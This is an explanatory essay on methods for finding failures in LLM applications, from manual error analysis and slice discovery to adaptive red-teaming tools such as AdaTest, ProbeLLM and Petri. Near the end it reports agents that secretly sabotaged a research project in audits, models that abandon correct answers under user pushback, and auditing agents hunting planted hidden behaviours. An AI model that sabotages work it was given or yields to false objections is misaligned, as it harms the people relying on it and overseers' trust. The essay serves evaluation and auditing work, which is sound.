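The rate for refunds already looks suspicious, and splitting refunds by payment method exposes the defect. The split takes almost no work because the shop's order records contain everything needed for this table. The hard part is thinking to split by payment method, since conversations differ in so many ways.

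### Reading the failures

One way to get an idea of how the application fails is to read varied traces, note what went wrong, group the notes and count how many fall in each group. The results depend heavily on how the reader takes the notes.

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, advise beginners to note the first thing that went wrong in each trace, because early errors often cause later ones. In a gift-card conversation, the assistant mentions only one of two payments, the customer complains that money is missing, and the assistant apologises for a refund error that never happened. A reader who logs every fault will record the false apology as a separate problem, although it would not have occurred if the assistant had mentioned both payments.

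The note should also describe the problem and leave its cause for later. "Told the customer about $30 of a $50 refund" is a good note. According to *AI Evals*, waiting to look for causes lets people read more traces and write better notes. It also advises against writing a detailed marking scheme beforehand, because readers change their minds about what counts as good once they see real conversations.

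One person who knows the business should judge the traces. After that person has annotated the first batch by hand, an AI agent can search the rest for similar failures, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion. If the agent makes suggestions earlier, it can bias the person's judgment. The person keeps reading until further traces reveal nothing new.

Suppose the shop's expert sorts the 109 failures from the sample of 5,000 and counts 34 wrong delivery dates, 26 conversations that should have gone to a human, 21 outdated returns policies, 9 incomplete refunds and 19 others. Incomplete refunds are the least common of the four named problems. But the sample contains perhaps 1,500 questions about delivery, so the assistant got about 2% of those wrong, while it failed on nine of the ten gift-card refunds. To calculate these rates, the team also has to count the conversations that went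 well.

Most of the evidence for manual reading comes from practitioners' own cases. *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products* (Husain, 2025) describes a team that read its conversation logs, sorted its failures in handling dates by type, and wrote tests for each type. Its success rate on dates rose from 33% to 95%. But this is one case, chosen by a consultant who teaches the method, and nobody knows what the team would have achieved without the method. The work is also slow. Husain and Shankar report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their projects.

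### Writing inputs for rare combinations

Reading a sample finds only the failures in it. To test a kind of request that the sample may lack, the team can write the inputs itself. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, recommend first listing dimensions, or ways requests differ, and choosing those where failures seem likely. The team writes about 20 combinations of values on these dimensions by hand and has a language model produce more. A separate prompt then turns each combination into a customer's message. Asking a model for test questions without such combinations tends to produce generic and repetitive ones.

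The shop might choose these dimensions:

- Task: refund, exchange, cancellation, delivery question or change of address
- Payment: card, bank transfer, gift card, or gift card plus card
- Language: English, Spanish or Polish
- Length: one line or several paragraphs

There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations, and six of them are refunds on orders with payment split between a gift card and a card. At a 95% failure rate, the assistant would fail on five or six of those. A random sample of 120 conversations has a 79% chance of containing no such refund. The team could also test fewer combinations, because 20 well-chosen inputs can include every pair of values at least once, including a refund on a split payment.

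The team has to include payment method when it divides the inputs. If it had listed type of customer instead, it could have written just as many tests without mentioning a gift card. It also has to run each message through the whole application, with a matching order in the test database.

Generating every combination and then removing the implausible ones guarantees that rare combinations are considered. Husain and Shankar find that a model asked to propose combinations directly gives more realistic ones but misses rare scenarios. Neither approach shows how common a failure is in real use. *Are there scenarios where synthetic data may not be reliable?* (2025) adds that model-written inputs are often unrealistic for specialised documents and for languages with little training data. So the results will be least reliable for the shop's rarest languages, for which it also has the fewest real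 conversations.

This kind of testing predates today's chatbots. CheckList, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2020, combines a list of language abilities with three types of test. The first type has a known right answer, the second changes a detail that should not affect the output, and the third makes an edit that should change the output in a known direction. For the shop, changing the customer's name should leave the refund the same, and adding a second payment method should add a second payment to the reply. The team can check both without writing a full reference answer.

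Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, count 41 tests in Ribeiro's work, covering three language tasks. For 32 of them, a simple program could not easily have picked out suitable examples from existing data. One such test checks that a model gives more weight to the opinion of a text's author than to other people's. Developers write such inputs themselves largely because of this difficulty.

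### Algorithms that look for weak groups

When nobody can name the right dimension to split by, an algorithm may still find the group, a task called slice discovery. Much of the research began with images, because a photograph has no column for "taken at night" that could be used to split the results.

Let F be 1 if the application fails on an input and 0 otherwise, and let S be 1 if the input belongs to a particular group. In terms of failure rates, the definition that Eyuboglu and colleagues use makes the group a weak slice if

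P(F = 1 | S = 1) > P(F = 1 | S = 0) + ε,

where ε is the smallest gap that matters to the team. For gift-card refunds the gap is 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93. The slice must also be coherent, meaning that a person can say what its members have in common. The algorithm receives the inputs and the results, but not S, and returns groups of its own. It succeeds if, for every weak slice, the share of members that belong to the slice is above a chosen threshold in at least one returned group.

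A returned group of three gift-card refunds would pass this test, even though it leaves out most of the slice. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) therefore also requires the returned groups to cover most of each weak slice. *CB-SLICE* (2026) argues that small, pure groups are preferable because they isolate a single failure mode. Three nearly identical failures are probably enough to show an engineer what to fix, but measuring the slice's failure rate requires a fair sample of its inputs.

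Domino, the algorithm that Eyuboglu and colleagues built, first converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that inputs with similar content are close together. It then fits a set of overlapping clusters to the data, choosing them to make the following sum as large as possible for the inputs as a whole:

Σⱼ P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ

Here j is a cluster, z is the input's embedding, y is the correct label and ŷ is the model's answer. If γ is zero, the clusters depend only on content. Raising γ produces clusters whose members share the same kind of mistake. On 1,235 test problems with known weak slices, Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. The Domino paper warns that the method could give people a false sense of security, and that they still need ordinary tests on representative data.

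PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, compresses the model's internal representation of each image to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third and clusters the images. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors. In the shop's sample, a cluster of ten gift-card refunds with nine failures would score 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, while a cluster of 1,000 ordinary conversations with 20 failures would score 0.02 × 20 = 0.4.

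Plumb and colleagues trained models with planted weaknesses to test how many the algorithms would find. PlaneSpot found 88% of them in simple artificial images but only 48% in real photographs, even with a looser definition of success. Domino found 38% in the photographs. Both did worse when a model had several weaknesses or when the weak group was rarer, which suggests they would struggle to find a defect that affects 0.2% of traffic.

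It is hard to say which algorithm is best, because each new method tends to win the comparison in the paper that introduces it. For example, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) found that on Domino's own benchmark, PlaneSpot did much worse than Domino on all three types of weakness, and the paper's new method beat both.

InfEmbed groups errors by their causes in the training data. For each test input, it estimates how much the model's error on that input would change if one training example were removed and the model retrained. It then groups inputs that the same training examples help or harm. *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) describes such inputs as "wrong for the same reason".

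Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on a classifier that sorts news stories into four topics with 93% accuracy. Nine groups, with 452 of the 7,600 test stories, contained over 90% of the errors. In one group, the classifier had labelled all 45 business stories as world news, perhaps because they mentioned foreign countries. In another group, of 139 stories, the reference labels themselves seemed to be wrong. InfEmbed needs the model's weights and training data, so a team that rents its model from another company can't use it. Wang and colleagues also point out that the test data must already contain the kind of error the team wants to find.

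### Slice discovery for language models

Language models are harder to analyse in this way because their outputs are open-ended. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that earlier methods dealt mainly with image classification and a few narrow language tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) nevertheless found sizeable weak groups for several combinations of language model and dataset, just by sorting questions by their existing labels.

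*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds such groups automatically. It has a language model describe the skill that each test item requires, then converts the descriptions into embeddings and clusters them. It splits each cluster into smaller ones until each holds a single item, which produces a tree of skills. At each branch, it tests whether the evaluated model's accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a branch as weak only if all its sufficiently large sub-branches are weak too, so it would not report a model as weak at algebra in general if the model were bad only at abstract algebra.

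In a set of competition maths problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of those that required counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those that required analysing geometry with trigonometry. EvalTree groups items only by the skills they require, without using the model's results, so each group also includes the items that the model got right. This is an important advantage over algorithms that form groups from the errors.

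But EvalTree might still miss the gift-card defect. It has the labelling model leave out an item's specific content, so all 250 refunds in the shop's sample could end up with the description "issuing a refund". The team would then see a failure rate of 5.7% and have to read the failures to learn why. To avoid this, the team could ask for descriptions that include the details of the order.

EvalTree also exposed a problem with graders. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models in a group of requests about sensitive communication. Many of these requests were toxic, and GPT-4 appeared weak because voters preferred models that complied over models that refused.

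In another approach, a person helps the algorithm form the groups by saying whether selected errors belong together. The algorithm uses the answers to choose which errors to show next. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, tried this on errors in detecting toxic comments. For several groups, the method achieved competitive accuracy with only 2–10% of the available labels.

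### What people learned from the slices

All these benchmarks compare an algorithm's groups with weaknesses researchers already know about. But a team wants to know whether looking at the groups gives people correct beliefs about its own model. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 15 computer science students and a model that recognises objects in photographs.

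The researchers prepared 60 groups of photographs: 20 from Domino, 20 from PlaneSpot and 20 of randomly chosen errors. Each student saw 12 groups, without knowing where they came from, and wrote down what kind of photograph the model seemed to be bad at. Three students saw each group, which gave 180 hypotheses. For each hypothesis, the researchers looked for up to 40 photographs that fitted the description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the hypothesis as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 percentage points below the model's accuracy for that kind of object. They found the minimum of 15 photographs for 136 of the 180 hypotheses.

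| Source of the group | Hypotheses that were correct |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. This supports the idea, although the evidence comes from only 20 groups per method and one model. Even with Domino, about a quarter of the hypotheses were wrong.

The students found the algorithms' groups easier to describe than random errors, and their hypotheses fitted about 13 of the 20 photographs shown, compared with about 9 for random errors. But a good fit did not make a hypothesis more likely to be correct. Hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all hypotheses based on the algorithms' groups. All three students gave the same hypothesis for only a quarter of these groups.

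Plumb and colleagues had already explained how a coherent group can mislead. Suppose that a model is right on 90% of photographs of zebras with people. An algorithm that looks for errors may return only the other 10%, and anyone who sees only those photographs will conclude that the model always fails on zebras with people. The shop could make the same mistake with its 34 wrong delivery dates, which form a coherent group with a failure rate of 100%, even though the assistant answered the other 1,466 delivery questions correctly.

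### Gathering every matching input

Yang and colleagues offer a remedy called SemSlicer. They treat the output of slice discovery or manual reading as a hypothesis. SemSlicer tests it by having a language model answer the same yes-or-no question, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?", about every input in a dataset. It collects all the inputs for which the answer is yes, including those the application handled well, and the team compares their failure rate with the overall rate.

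Developers rarely divide inputs this way without such a tool. In 20 popular projects on a site for sharing evaluations, Yang and colleagues found that people split their results almost entirely by existing labels or by properties that a short program could compute, such as length. Keyword searches are a poor substitute. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for the word "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location, and a carefully tuned list of phrases found 65%.

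SemSlicer was tested on 26 slices whose true members were known. Measured on those true members, accuracy was significantly lower on seven slices than on the dataset as a whole. SemSlicer's own versions of the slices were far from perfect, but it still identified all seven and raised only one false alarm. Gathering one slice from 6,000 comments cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for human workers.

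For gift-card refunds, the shop can use its payment records, which are more accurate than any model. It would need something like SemSlicer for a group such as "customers who are buying a present for someone else". Rare groups are difficult to identify accurately. If a group has 10 true members among 5,000 conversations and the model wrongly adds 1% of the rest, the slice will have about 60 members. A true failure rate of 95% would then appear to be about 18%. The team would still notice this, because it is eight times the average, but they could miss a milder weakness.

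### Testing many groups at once

Slicing makes it easy to examine hundreds of groups, and some will look bad by luck. Suppose the team examines 200 groups of ten conversations each, and the assistant's true failure rate is 2.19% in every group. The chance of two or more failures in a group of ten is 1.9%, so about four of the 200 groups will show a failure rate of 20% or more. Each of those groups would be statistically significant by the usual test if examined alone, and someone could probably invent a plausible reason for its failures.

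This is the multiple-comparisons problem. The simplest correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025 for 200 groups. The result for gift-card refunds would still be statistically significant, since nine failures out of ten would happen by chance less than once in a trillion groups. But a group with a true failure rate of 20% would usually show only about two failures in ten, which is too few to meet the corrected threshold, so it would be ruled out along with the groups that failed by chance.

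A fresh sample separates the groups that are really weak from those that looked weak by chance. The team writes a description of each suspicious group, then draws 100 new conversations at random from those that fit it. About two of them will fail if the group's true failure rate is 2.19%, and about 20 if it is 20%. Bad luck in the first sample does not carry over to the second. The team is also now testing only a few groups, so it needs a much milder correction for multiple comparisons.

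The shop would need to draw about 50,000 conversations from all traffic to find 100 more gift-card refunds. It can instead search its records for these refunds and draw from the 2,000 that arrive each month. It must include the successful ones, or it will repeat the mistake with the zebras. If it changes a group's description after seeing the new results, it needs another fresh sample to test the new description.

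Published tools often leave this correction to the user. Zeng and colleagues say that EvalTree does not correct for the number of branches it tests, and suggest allowing for this when choosing the accuracy threshold. They checked its findings on separate test items, and accuracy in the groups it had identified as weak generally stayed below the threshold. Yang and colleagues mention no correction for their 26 comparisons. At a significance threshold of 0.05, about one of those would appear significant by chance if no slice differed from the average, so one of the seven "known" weak slices may not be weak.

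## The case for searching adaptively for failures

The assistant correctly handles about 4,891 of the 5,000 conversations in the shop's random sample. Running and grading those mostly confirms what the team already knew, and uses a larger share of the testing budget as the assistant improves. The argument for adaptive search is that a team should test where failures are likely and use each result to help choose the next test.

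Choosing test inputs based on earlier failures can reveal more failures in far fewer tests than random sampling. In random traffic, the gift-card refund defect causes one failure in about 526 conversations. After the first failure, the team can change the amount, the wording or the language, and nearly every variant will fail too.

Writing tests for every payment method would also expose the defect, but only if somebody thinks to test payment methods. Adaptive search makes finding the defect more likely by having a language model propose many variations, then generating more like the ones on which the application fails.

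Fixed tests also become outdated. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined a test from February 2024 that checks whether a model sticks to a correct answer when the user wrongly objects. Models released within a year passed it almost perfectly. The researchers then trained a language model to write the objections, rewarding it whenever the target model gave in. After a few thousand queries, its attempts succeeded 45% of the time on average. The newer models could still fail in this way, but on different inputs from those in the test.

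### A person and a model writing tests together

AdaTest is an early tool of this kind. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, started from the fact that a language model can write hundreds of tests quickly but many of them make no sense, while a person writes slowly but can recognise a bad test at a glance. Their tool repeats four steps:

1. The user opens a topic that already contains a few tests. Each test is an input with an expectation about the output.
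2. The tool puts about seven of these into a prompt, usually with the ones closest to failing at the end, where they have the most influence. A language model (GPT-3 at the time) then writes between 25 and 150 new tests.
3. The tool runs the new tests on the target model and sorts them by how badly they fail.
4. The user reads only the top few and keeps the valid ones, which can go into the next prompt.

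The sorting uses the target's confidence, so even a passing test can point towards a failure. One user began with "This is not good", and a sentiment classifier correctly gave it no chance of being positive. The user kept accepting suggestions with higher scores, and the third was "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the classifier called positive with 94% confidence. The shop's grader reports only a pass or a fail, so a search there gets no such hints until a test fails. A grader that scored each reply on a scale might provide them.

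Ribeiro and Lundberg asked ten experts to find as many failures as they could in eight-minute sessions, using either AdaTest or CheckList, the older method of writing tests from templates. The experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, after the researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates. On some of the topics, published CheckList tests had found error rates of 4% or less in the same classifier.

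Another 24 people, with no technical background, looked for harmless political statements that a classifier would call toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as with an improved version of Dynabench, a tool for trying to fool a model by hand. But they always used the Dynabench version first, so practice may explain some of the difference. The experts used the two tools in random order, which makes their result more convincing.

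The search is also useful after a repair, because a repair can introduce new failures. Ribeiro and Lundberg retrained a sentiment model that had been calling neutral statements about immigration negative, and another round of testing showed that it had begun to call negative ones neutral. If the shop tells its assistant to always mention both payments, it should check that the assistant doesn't tell customers who paid by card about a second payment that never existed.

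*Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (Rastogi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) describes AdaTest++, which gives the user more control. Users can request a kind of test in ordinary words, and they can reuse prompts based on how experts search. Six practitioners used the tool for 30 minutes each and found 0.83 failures per minute, across 26 topics. The tool's language model wrote 80% of the failing tests in one task and 64% in the other. People still supplied many of the first ideas, such as one participant who started with arithmetic because a child's maths textbook was nearby.

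Earlier AdaTest studies found 0.6 to 2 failures per minute, but they gave people a topic and some starting tests. The later study had only six participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how much the additions helped. One addition, the option to mark a result "not sure", still seems worth copying. Users chose it about six times each when testing a question-answering system, often because nobody had decided what a good answer would be. A team that finds such cases before release can write a policy for them.

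### How ProbeLLM decides what to test next

ProbeLLM automates the whole loop. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, designed it for questions with a definite right answer. It begins with questions that the target model has already got wrong, and a second language model, the generator, writes new ones from them in two ways:

- The broad search (called Macro) groups the earlier questions by topic, shows the generator a typical question from each group and asks for one on a different topic.
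- The local search (called Micro) takes one earlier question and changes details in it, such as a name or an attribute.

Each search keeps its questions in a tree. Each node holds a question that the target has answered, along with the right answer, the target's answer and the verdict. The nodes below it hold questions that the generator derived from that question. For each node v, ProbeLLM counts the number of tests N(v) generated from v or its descendants and the number of failures E(v) among them. The observed failure rate of that branch is p̂(v) = E(v)/N(v).

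To choose where to generate the next question, the program starts at the top of the tree. If a node u already has its maximum number of children, the program moves to the child v with the highest value of

p̂(v) + β √(ln N(u) / N(v)).

The second term is an exploration bonus, weighted by the constant β, which shrinks as a branch accumulates tests. When the program reaches a node with room for another child, it generates a question there, tests it and updates the counts along the whole path. The program uses the same rule to choose between the broad and the local search.

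Suppose the shop runs such a search with β = 0.5, and one question has three children, about refunds, changes of address and delivery dates. The question's count is 43, which is the 40 tests below the children plus the three that created them.

| Branch | Tests | Failures | Failure rate | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | 15 | 6 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Changes of address | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
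| Delivery dates | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.42 |

The next test is on refunds. If it fails, the total for refunds rises to 0.68 and the search stays there. If it passes, the total falls to 0.62 and the search moves to changes of address, where five tests are too few to rule out a problem. Without the bonus, the search would leave refunds only after about 15 passes in a row.

A search like this needs correct answers to the new questions it generates. ProbeLLM's generator can run Python code and search the web, both to write a question and to check its answer. If its code fails, it can retry up to three times before ProbeLLM discards the question. The shop has a better way to get these answers, because a short program can read a test order and calculate the refund due to each payment method.

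When the search ends, a language model describes each error, and ProbeLLM clusters the failures by question and error description combined, leaving isolated ones ungrouped. It then selects a few typical failures from each cluster and a few from its edge, and pairs each edge failure with the most similar question that the target answered correctly. A language model uses this evidence to describe the failure mode.

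The nearby successes make the description accurate. If every failure in a cluster mentions a gift card, but the assistant correctly handles a refund on an order paid entirely by gift card, then "refunds to gift cards" is too broad a description and the problem must lie in the split payment. People who looked only at a model's errors on zebra photographs could not have made this comparison.

### What ProbeLLM found

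Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested 12 models, starting from five public benchmarks and allowing 100 new questions per benchmark. The models failed on between 31% and 90% of the questions, depending on the model and benchmark. Llama-3.1-8B failed on 71–90%, compared with 38–67% when tested with an earlier tool, AutoDetect, and 35–46% with PAIR. The comparison with PAIR is loose, because PAIR's rate is the share of starting questions for which it eventually made the model fail, however many attempts that took.

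The number of distinct failure groups matters more to a team. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failures formed 2 groups on the original benchmarks and 11 on ProbeLLM's questions. For Llama-3.1-8B the numbers were 4 and 19. The benchmark groups were much larger, so some of the difference may reflect how finely the clustering divided the failures. But when the researchers clustered an equal mix of both sets, many groups contained only ProbeLLM's failures. In five of the models, between 32% and 51% of the failures ProbeLLM found fitted no group.

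The researchers also varied parts of the method:

- Deeper trees produced higher failure rates on four of the five benchmarks.
- Questions written with tools exposed more failures than simple rewordings.
- The balance between broad and local search had no consistent relation to the failure rate.
- Changing the clustering settings left the groups fairly stable, with average consistency scores between 0.55 and 0.82 out of 1.

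None of these tests replaces the selection rule with a random choice of branch, so they don't show how much of the success comes from the rule and how much comes from having a generator with good tools. The cost is low, at roughly five to ten cents per question.

### Training a model to ask the questions

ProbeLLM's generator never changes, however many questions it writes. Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, instead trained the questioner itself by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a reward more likely. The targets were models that answer questions about photographs. The questioner looks at a photograph and writes two questions, the target answers, and a verifier model judges both. Leaving out scaling constants, the reward for one question is

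(d₁ + d₂) · V · (1 − C) − (1 − V).

V is 1 if the question is valid, and C is 1 if the target answers correctly. The reward is therefore −1 for an invalid question and 0 for a valid one that the target answers correctly. The two diversity terms scale the reward for a failure. d₁ is higher when a question is less similar to earlier ones that the target got wrong on the same photograph. d₂ is 1/(1 + k), where k is the number of stored questions that begin with the same two words. If nine stored questions begin with "How many", d₂ for another such question is 0.1.

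After training on 1,000 photographs, the questioner wrote valid questions that a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, failed 47.6% of the time, compared with 39.9% for the best method without reinforcement learning and 32.2% for the untrained questioner. The trained questioner's questions tested 126 different skills, such as counting or reading signs, compared with 109 for the best of the other methods. These counts include every skill tested, whether or not the model was bad at it. First training the questioner on existing collections of hard questions raised the failure rate to 50.7% but reduced the number of skills tested to 109.

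Early in training, the questions were short and asked about whole objects, such as how many there were. Later questions asked about identity and anomalies, or described an object indirectly so that the target had to work out which one was meant. One late question identified a traffic light by its position relative to both a train and a stop sign.

The reinforcement-learning methods tested 11 skills that no other method tested, and the target failed about half of the questions on those skills. They missed six skills that other methods tested, on which the target failed about 28% of the time. The questioner concentrated on skills where failures were most common, as its reward encouraged, and left some milder weaknesses untested.

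A low hit rate can also mean that the questioner is too weak. Against a stronger 8-billion-parameter target, the same small questioner succeeded 29% of the time, and a larger questioner 39%.

### Agents that hold whole conversations

Some failures need several turns to develop, like the false apology that follows a complaint about missing money. Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, tests for these. A person writes a short instruction called a seed, which describes a scenario. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the surroundings and talks to the target, and a judge model scores the transcript. The auditor can normally go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. (For the experiments in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026), the researchers switched this off and allowed 30 auditor turns.)

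Petri comes with more than 170 seeds, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*. The shop could add its own, telling the auditor to play a customer who notices that a refund is $20 short and keeps asking why.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported the release of Petri 3.0 in May 2026 and the tool's move to an independent nonprofit. Anthropic says this version separates the auditor from the target, so that users can change either one, and connects Petri to Bloom, a tool for studying one behaviour in depth. Dish is probably the most useful addition for teams that build applications. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* describes how Dish runs the target inside its real production software, with the real instructions and tools, while the auditor behaves like a human user.

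Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, uses reinforcement learning to train "investigator agents" to write realistic prompts that bring out a behaviour described in words. Most prompts won't bring out a rare behaviour, so Transluce devised a way to calculate a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses fit the description. The lab's summary of this work appears in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*.

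*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), a public catalogue from the lab's latest search, collects over 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models. One model replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat. Another made a sexual advance to someone who had asked about cleaning grout. Some of the prompts came from a search that evolved them towards a behaviour, and others came from generating and testing a very large number. The catalogue covers only replies to single prompts, so it can't show failures that build up over a conversation.

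Researchers test auditing agents by planting a flaw in a model and asking an agent to find it. In one such test in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, a single agent succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on its early guesses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. *AuditBench* (2026), a later test of auditing tools on models with hidden behaviours, likewise found that the best tools use helper models to generate varied prompts.

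An audit that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such flaw. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has a flaw of this kind, and that the agents never report a flaw that isn't there. A clean result from one agent lowers the probability to 47%, and one from the pooled agents lowers it to 37%. Ordinary defects like the shop's should be easier to find than flaws that researchers have hidden on purpose.

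### Searches that find the grader's mistakes

A search rewarded for outputs that a grader marks as failures will favor any output marked that way, including good ones that were misjudged. When Chowdhury and colleagues searched for advice that encouraged self-harm, their first grader counted a suggestion to put ice on the skin as such advice. They report that automated searches often exploit grading errors like this, especially when real examples are hard to find.

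Checking answers with tools reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Human reviewers judged 93.6% of ProbeLLM's reference answers to be correct, so about 6% of questions had a wrong one. If the target model answers such a question correctly, ProbeLLM wrongly records a failure. Llama-3.1-8B failed on about 80% of questions, so these false failures could make up at most 8% of its total. GPT-5.2 failed on only about 29%, so they could make up as much as 22% of its total if the reference answers were equally reliable.

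Faulty questions account for a larger share of recorded failures as the application improves, just as a grader's false alarms do on a random sample. An adaptive search can raise that share further, because the selection rule favours branches with many recorded failures and local variants of a faulty question may repeat its mistake. ProbeLLM's results may show this effect. All four target models in the comparison appeared to fail more often when Llama-3.3-70B generated the questions than when Claude 4.5 Sonnet did. GPT-5.2's average failure rate was 46% with Llama and 32% with Claude. Huang, Jiang and colleagues take the high rates as evidence that the method works with different generators, but a generator that writes more faulty questions would produce the same pattern.

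Chowdhury and colleagues used human labels to correct their graders. A person labelled transcripts that the search had found, and where the grader's output differed, a language model revised the grader's instructions to match the person's labels. They repeated this until the grader's output consistently matched the labels. Because the transcripts came from the search, the labelling effort went to cases that exposed the grader's weaknesses.

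A team can also measure the final results with a grader it did not use during the search. Jain and colleagues trained their questioner against one verifier and calculated the published hit rates with a different model, Gemini 3 Flash. Human judges agreed with Gemini on only 75% of the target's answers, which is a lot of disagreement compared with an improvement of eight percentage points. The researchers say their human study nevertheless confirms that the additional failures are real.

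### Inputs no customer would send

As models improve, finding their failures takes more searching. ProbeLLM found 16 groups of failures in GPT-3.5 and five in GPT-5.2. One of the five concerned hyperfine splitting, a topic in a specialised kind of spectroscopy. This is a real gap in the model's knowledge, but it doesn't matter to the shop.

Starting the search from real conversations keeps it closer to what customers ask, and ProbeLLM can start from any prompts. Someone who knows the users can then reject implausible tests. In the AdaTest study with non-experts, raters accepted other people's tests about twice as often when the writers used their own political perspective as when they imitated the other side. So a customer-service employee will probably write more believable complaints than an engineer.

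Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a classifier that reads each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and requests a rewrite if the message looks implausible. It also gave the seeds more concrete background. Together, the two changes reduced explicit signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%.

They also had the side effect of moving the opportunities to misbehave later in the conversation, among routine material, where some models missed them. If a model then misbehaves less often, it may be because it missed the opportunity.

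In March 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which it gave the auditor real instructions, tool definitions and code to work with. Its audits were judged more realistic in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%, but the rate at which the target cheated did not change significantly. The unrealistic audits may have been accurate enough for this behaviour. But the improved audits were still judged less realistic in about two thirds of comparisons, so a more realistic test could give a different answer.

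### Many copies of one failure

Once a search finds an input that causes a failure, repeating it is the easiest way to earn more reward. When Jain and colleagues removed both diversity terms from their reward, the hit rate rose from 47.6% to 66.7%, but the questioner settled on a few templates, such as "How many", and tested 108 skills instead of 126. In experiments on multi-turn conversations, Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that their questioner sent the same message at every turn until they penalised overlapping text.

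The hit rate is a poor way to compare two searches. When Jain and colleagues had the questioner write four questions per photograph instead of two, the hit rate fell to 42.8% but the number of skills rose to 137. A team looking for unknown defects should usually prefer more skills to a higher hit rate.

Diversity rewards measure differences in wording or topic, so they can treat two questions as different even when the application fails on both for the same reason. For example, they would reward a refund request in Polish and one in English as different, even though both expose the same missing payment. Grouping failures by what went wrong, as ProbeLLM does, deals with this better.

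Some repetition in the search is useful. If the application fails on one gift-card refund request, the failure could be an accident, and testing ten variants shows whether it persists and where it stops. Once the team knows this, further variants are wasted effort. The team can then fix the defect before searching further, or change the search so that it no longer rewards that kind of failure.

### Estimating the rate in use

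Suppose the shop's search writes 400 conversations and the assistant fails on 240. The 60% hit rate reflects how the search chose its tests, and it would change if the search ran longer or started elsewhere. Anthropic similarly says that Petri's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because their absolute values depend on the largely arbitrary number of seeds that could bring out each behaviour.

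Even comparisons between models can mislead if the search concentrated on some of them. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for AI agents that would secretly sabotage a research project. In the resulting scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 11 of 20 runs, another model did so once, and the other ten models never did. But they had developed the scenario by testing it mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that other models may look better only because nobody found a version of the scenario that would lead them to sabotage the project, and that 20 runs are too few for a ranking.

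Repeated runs of one scenario can also differ more than they should. *Improving Petri Scheming Audits with Environment Blueprints* points out that by default, Petri's auditor generates new files, user replies and other parts of the environment for each run.

Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many new responses to the prompts in their catalogue. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others in almost all of them. Resampling removes the effect of luck in the original search and gives a reliable failure probability for each kind of prompt. But a team can learn how often users send such prompts only from its own traffic.

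The shop can search its records for refunds on split payments to find their share of traffic, then replay a random sample of them to find how often the application fails. Multiplying the two gives the defect's rate in use. OpenAI had no such step to connect its difficult prompts to ordinary traffic, which helps explain why results on those prompts were such a poor guide to changes in real failure rates.

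Sometimes the records contain no matching conversations. By the rule of three, a kind of request that never appears among a million independent conversations probably makes up fewer than three in a million. The team can then reasonably postpone fixing a failure that gives a customer the wrong delivery date, but it should still fix one that would send a customer's bank details to someone else.

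## The case for estimating rare failures statistically

Suppose the shop's assistant sends one customer's bank details to another about once in a million conversations, which at the shop's volume is once a month. The team would want to know this before release but can hardly test for it directly, because by the rule of three it would need three million conversations without a leak to rule out a rate of one in a million.

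A much smaller test may still contain useful information, because some inputs bring the application closer to failing than others. If the team can measure how close, it can estimate how often the failure will occur in use, even if the test produced no failures. It can then decide whether that rate is acceptable, which it can't do from a list of failures found by adaptive search.

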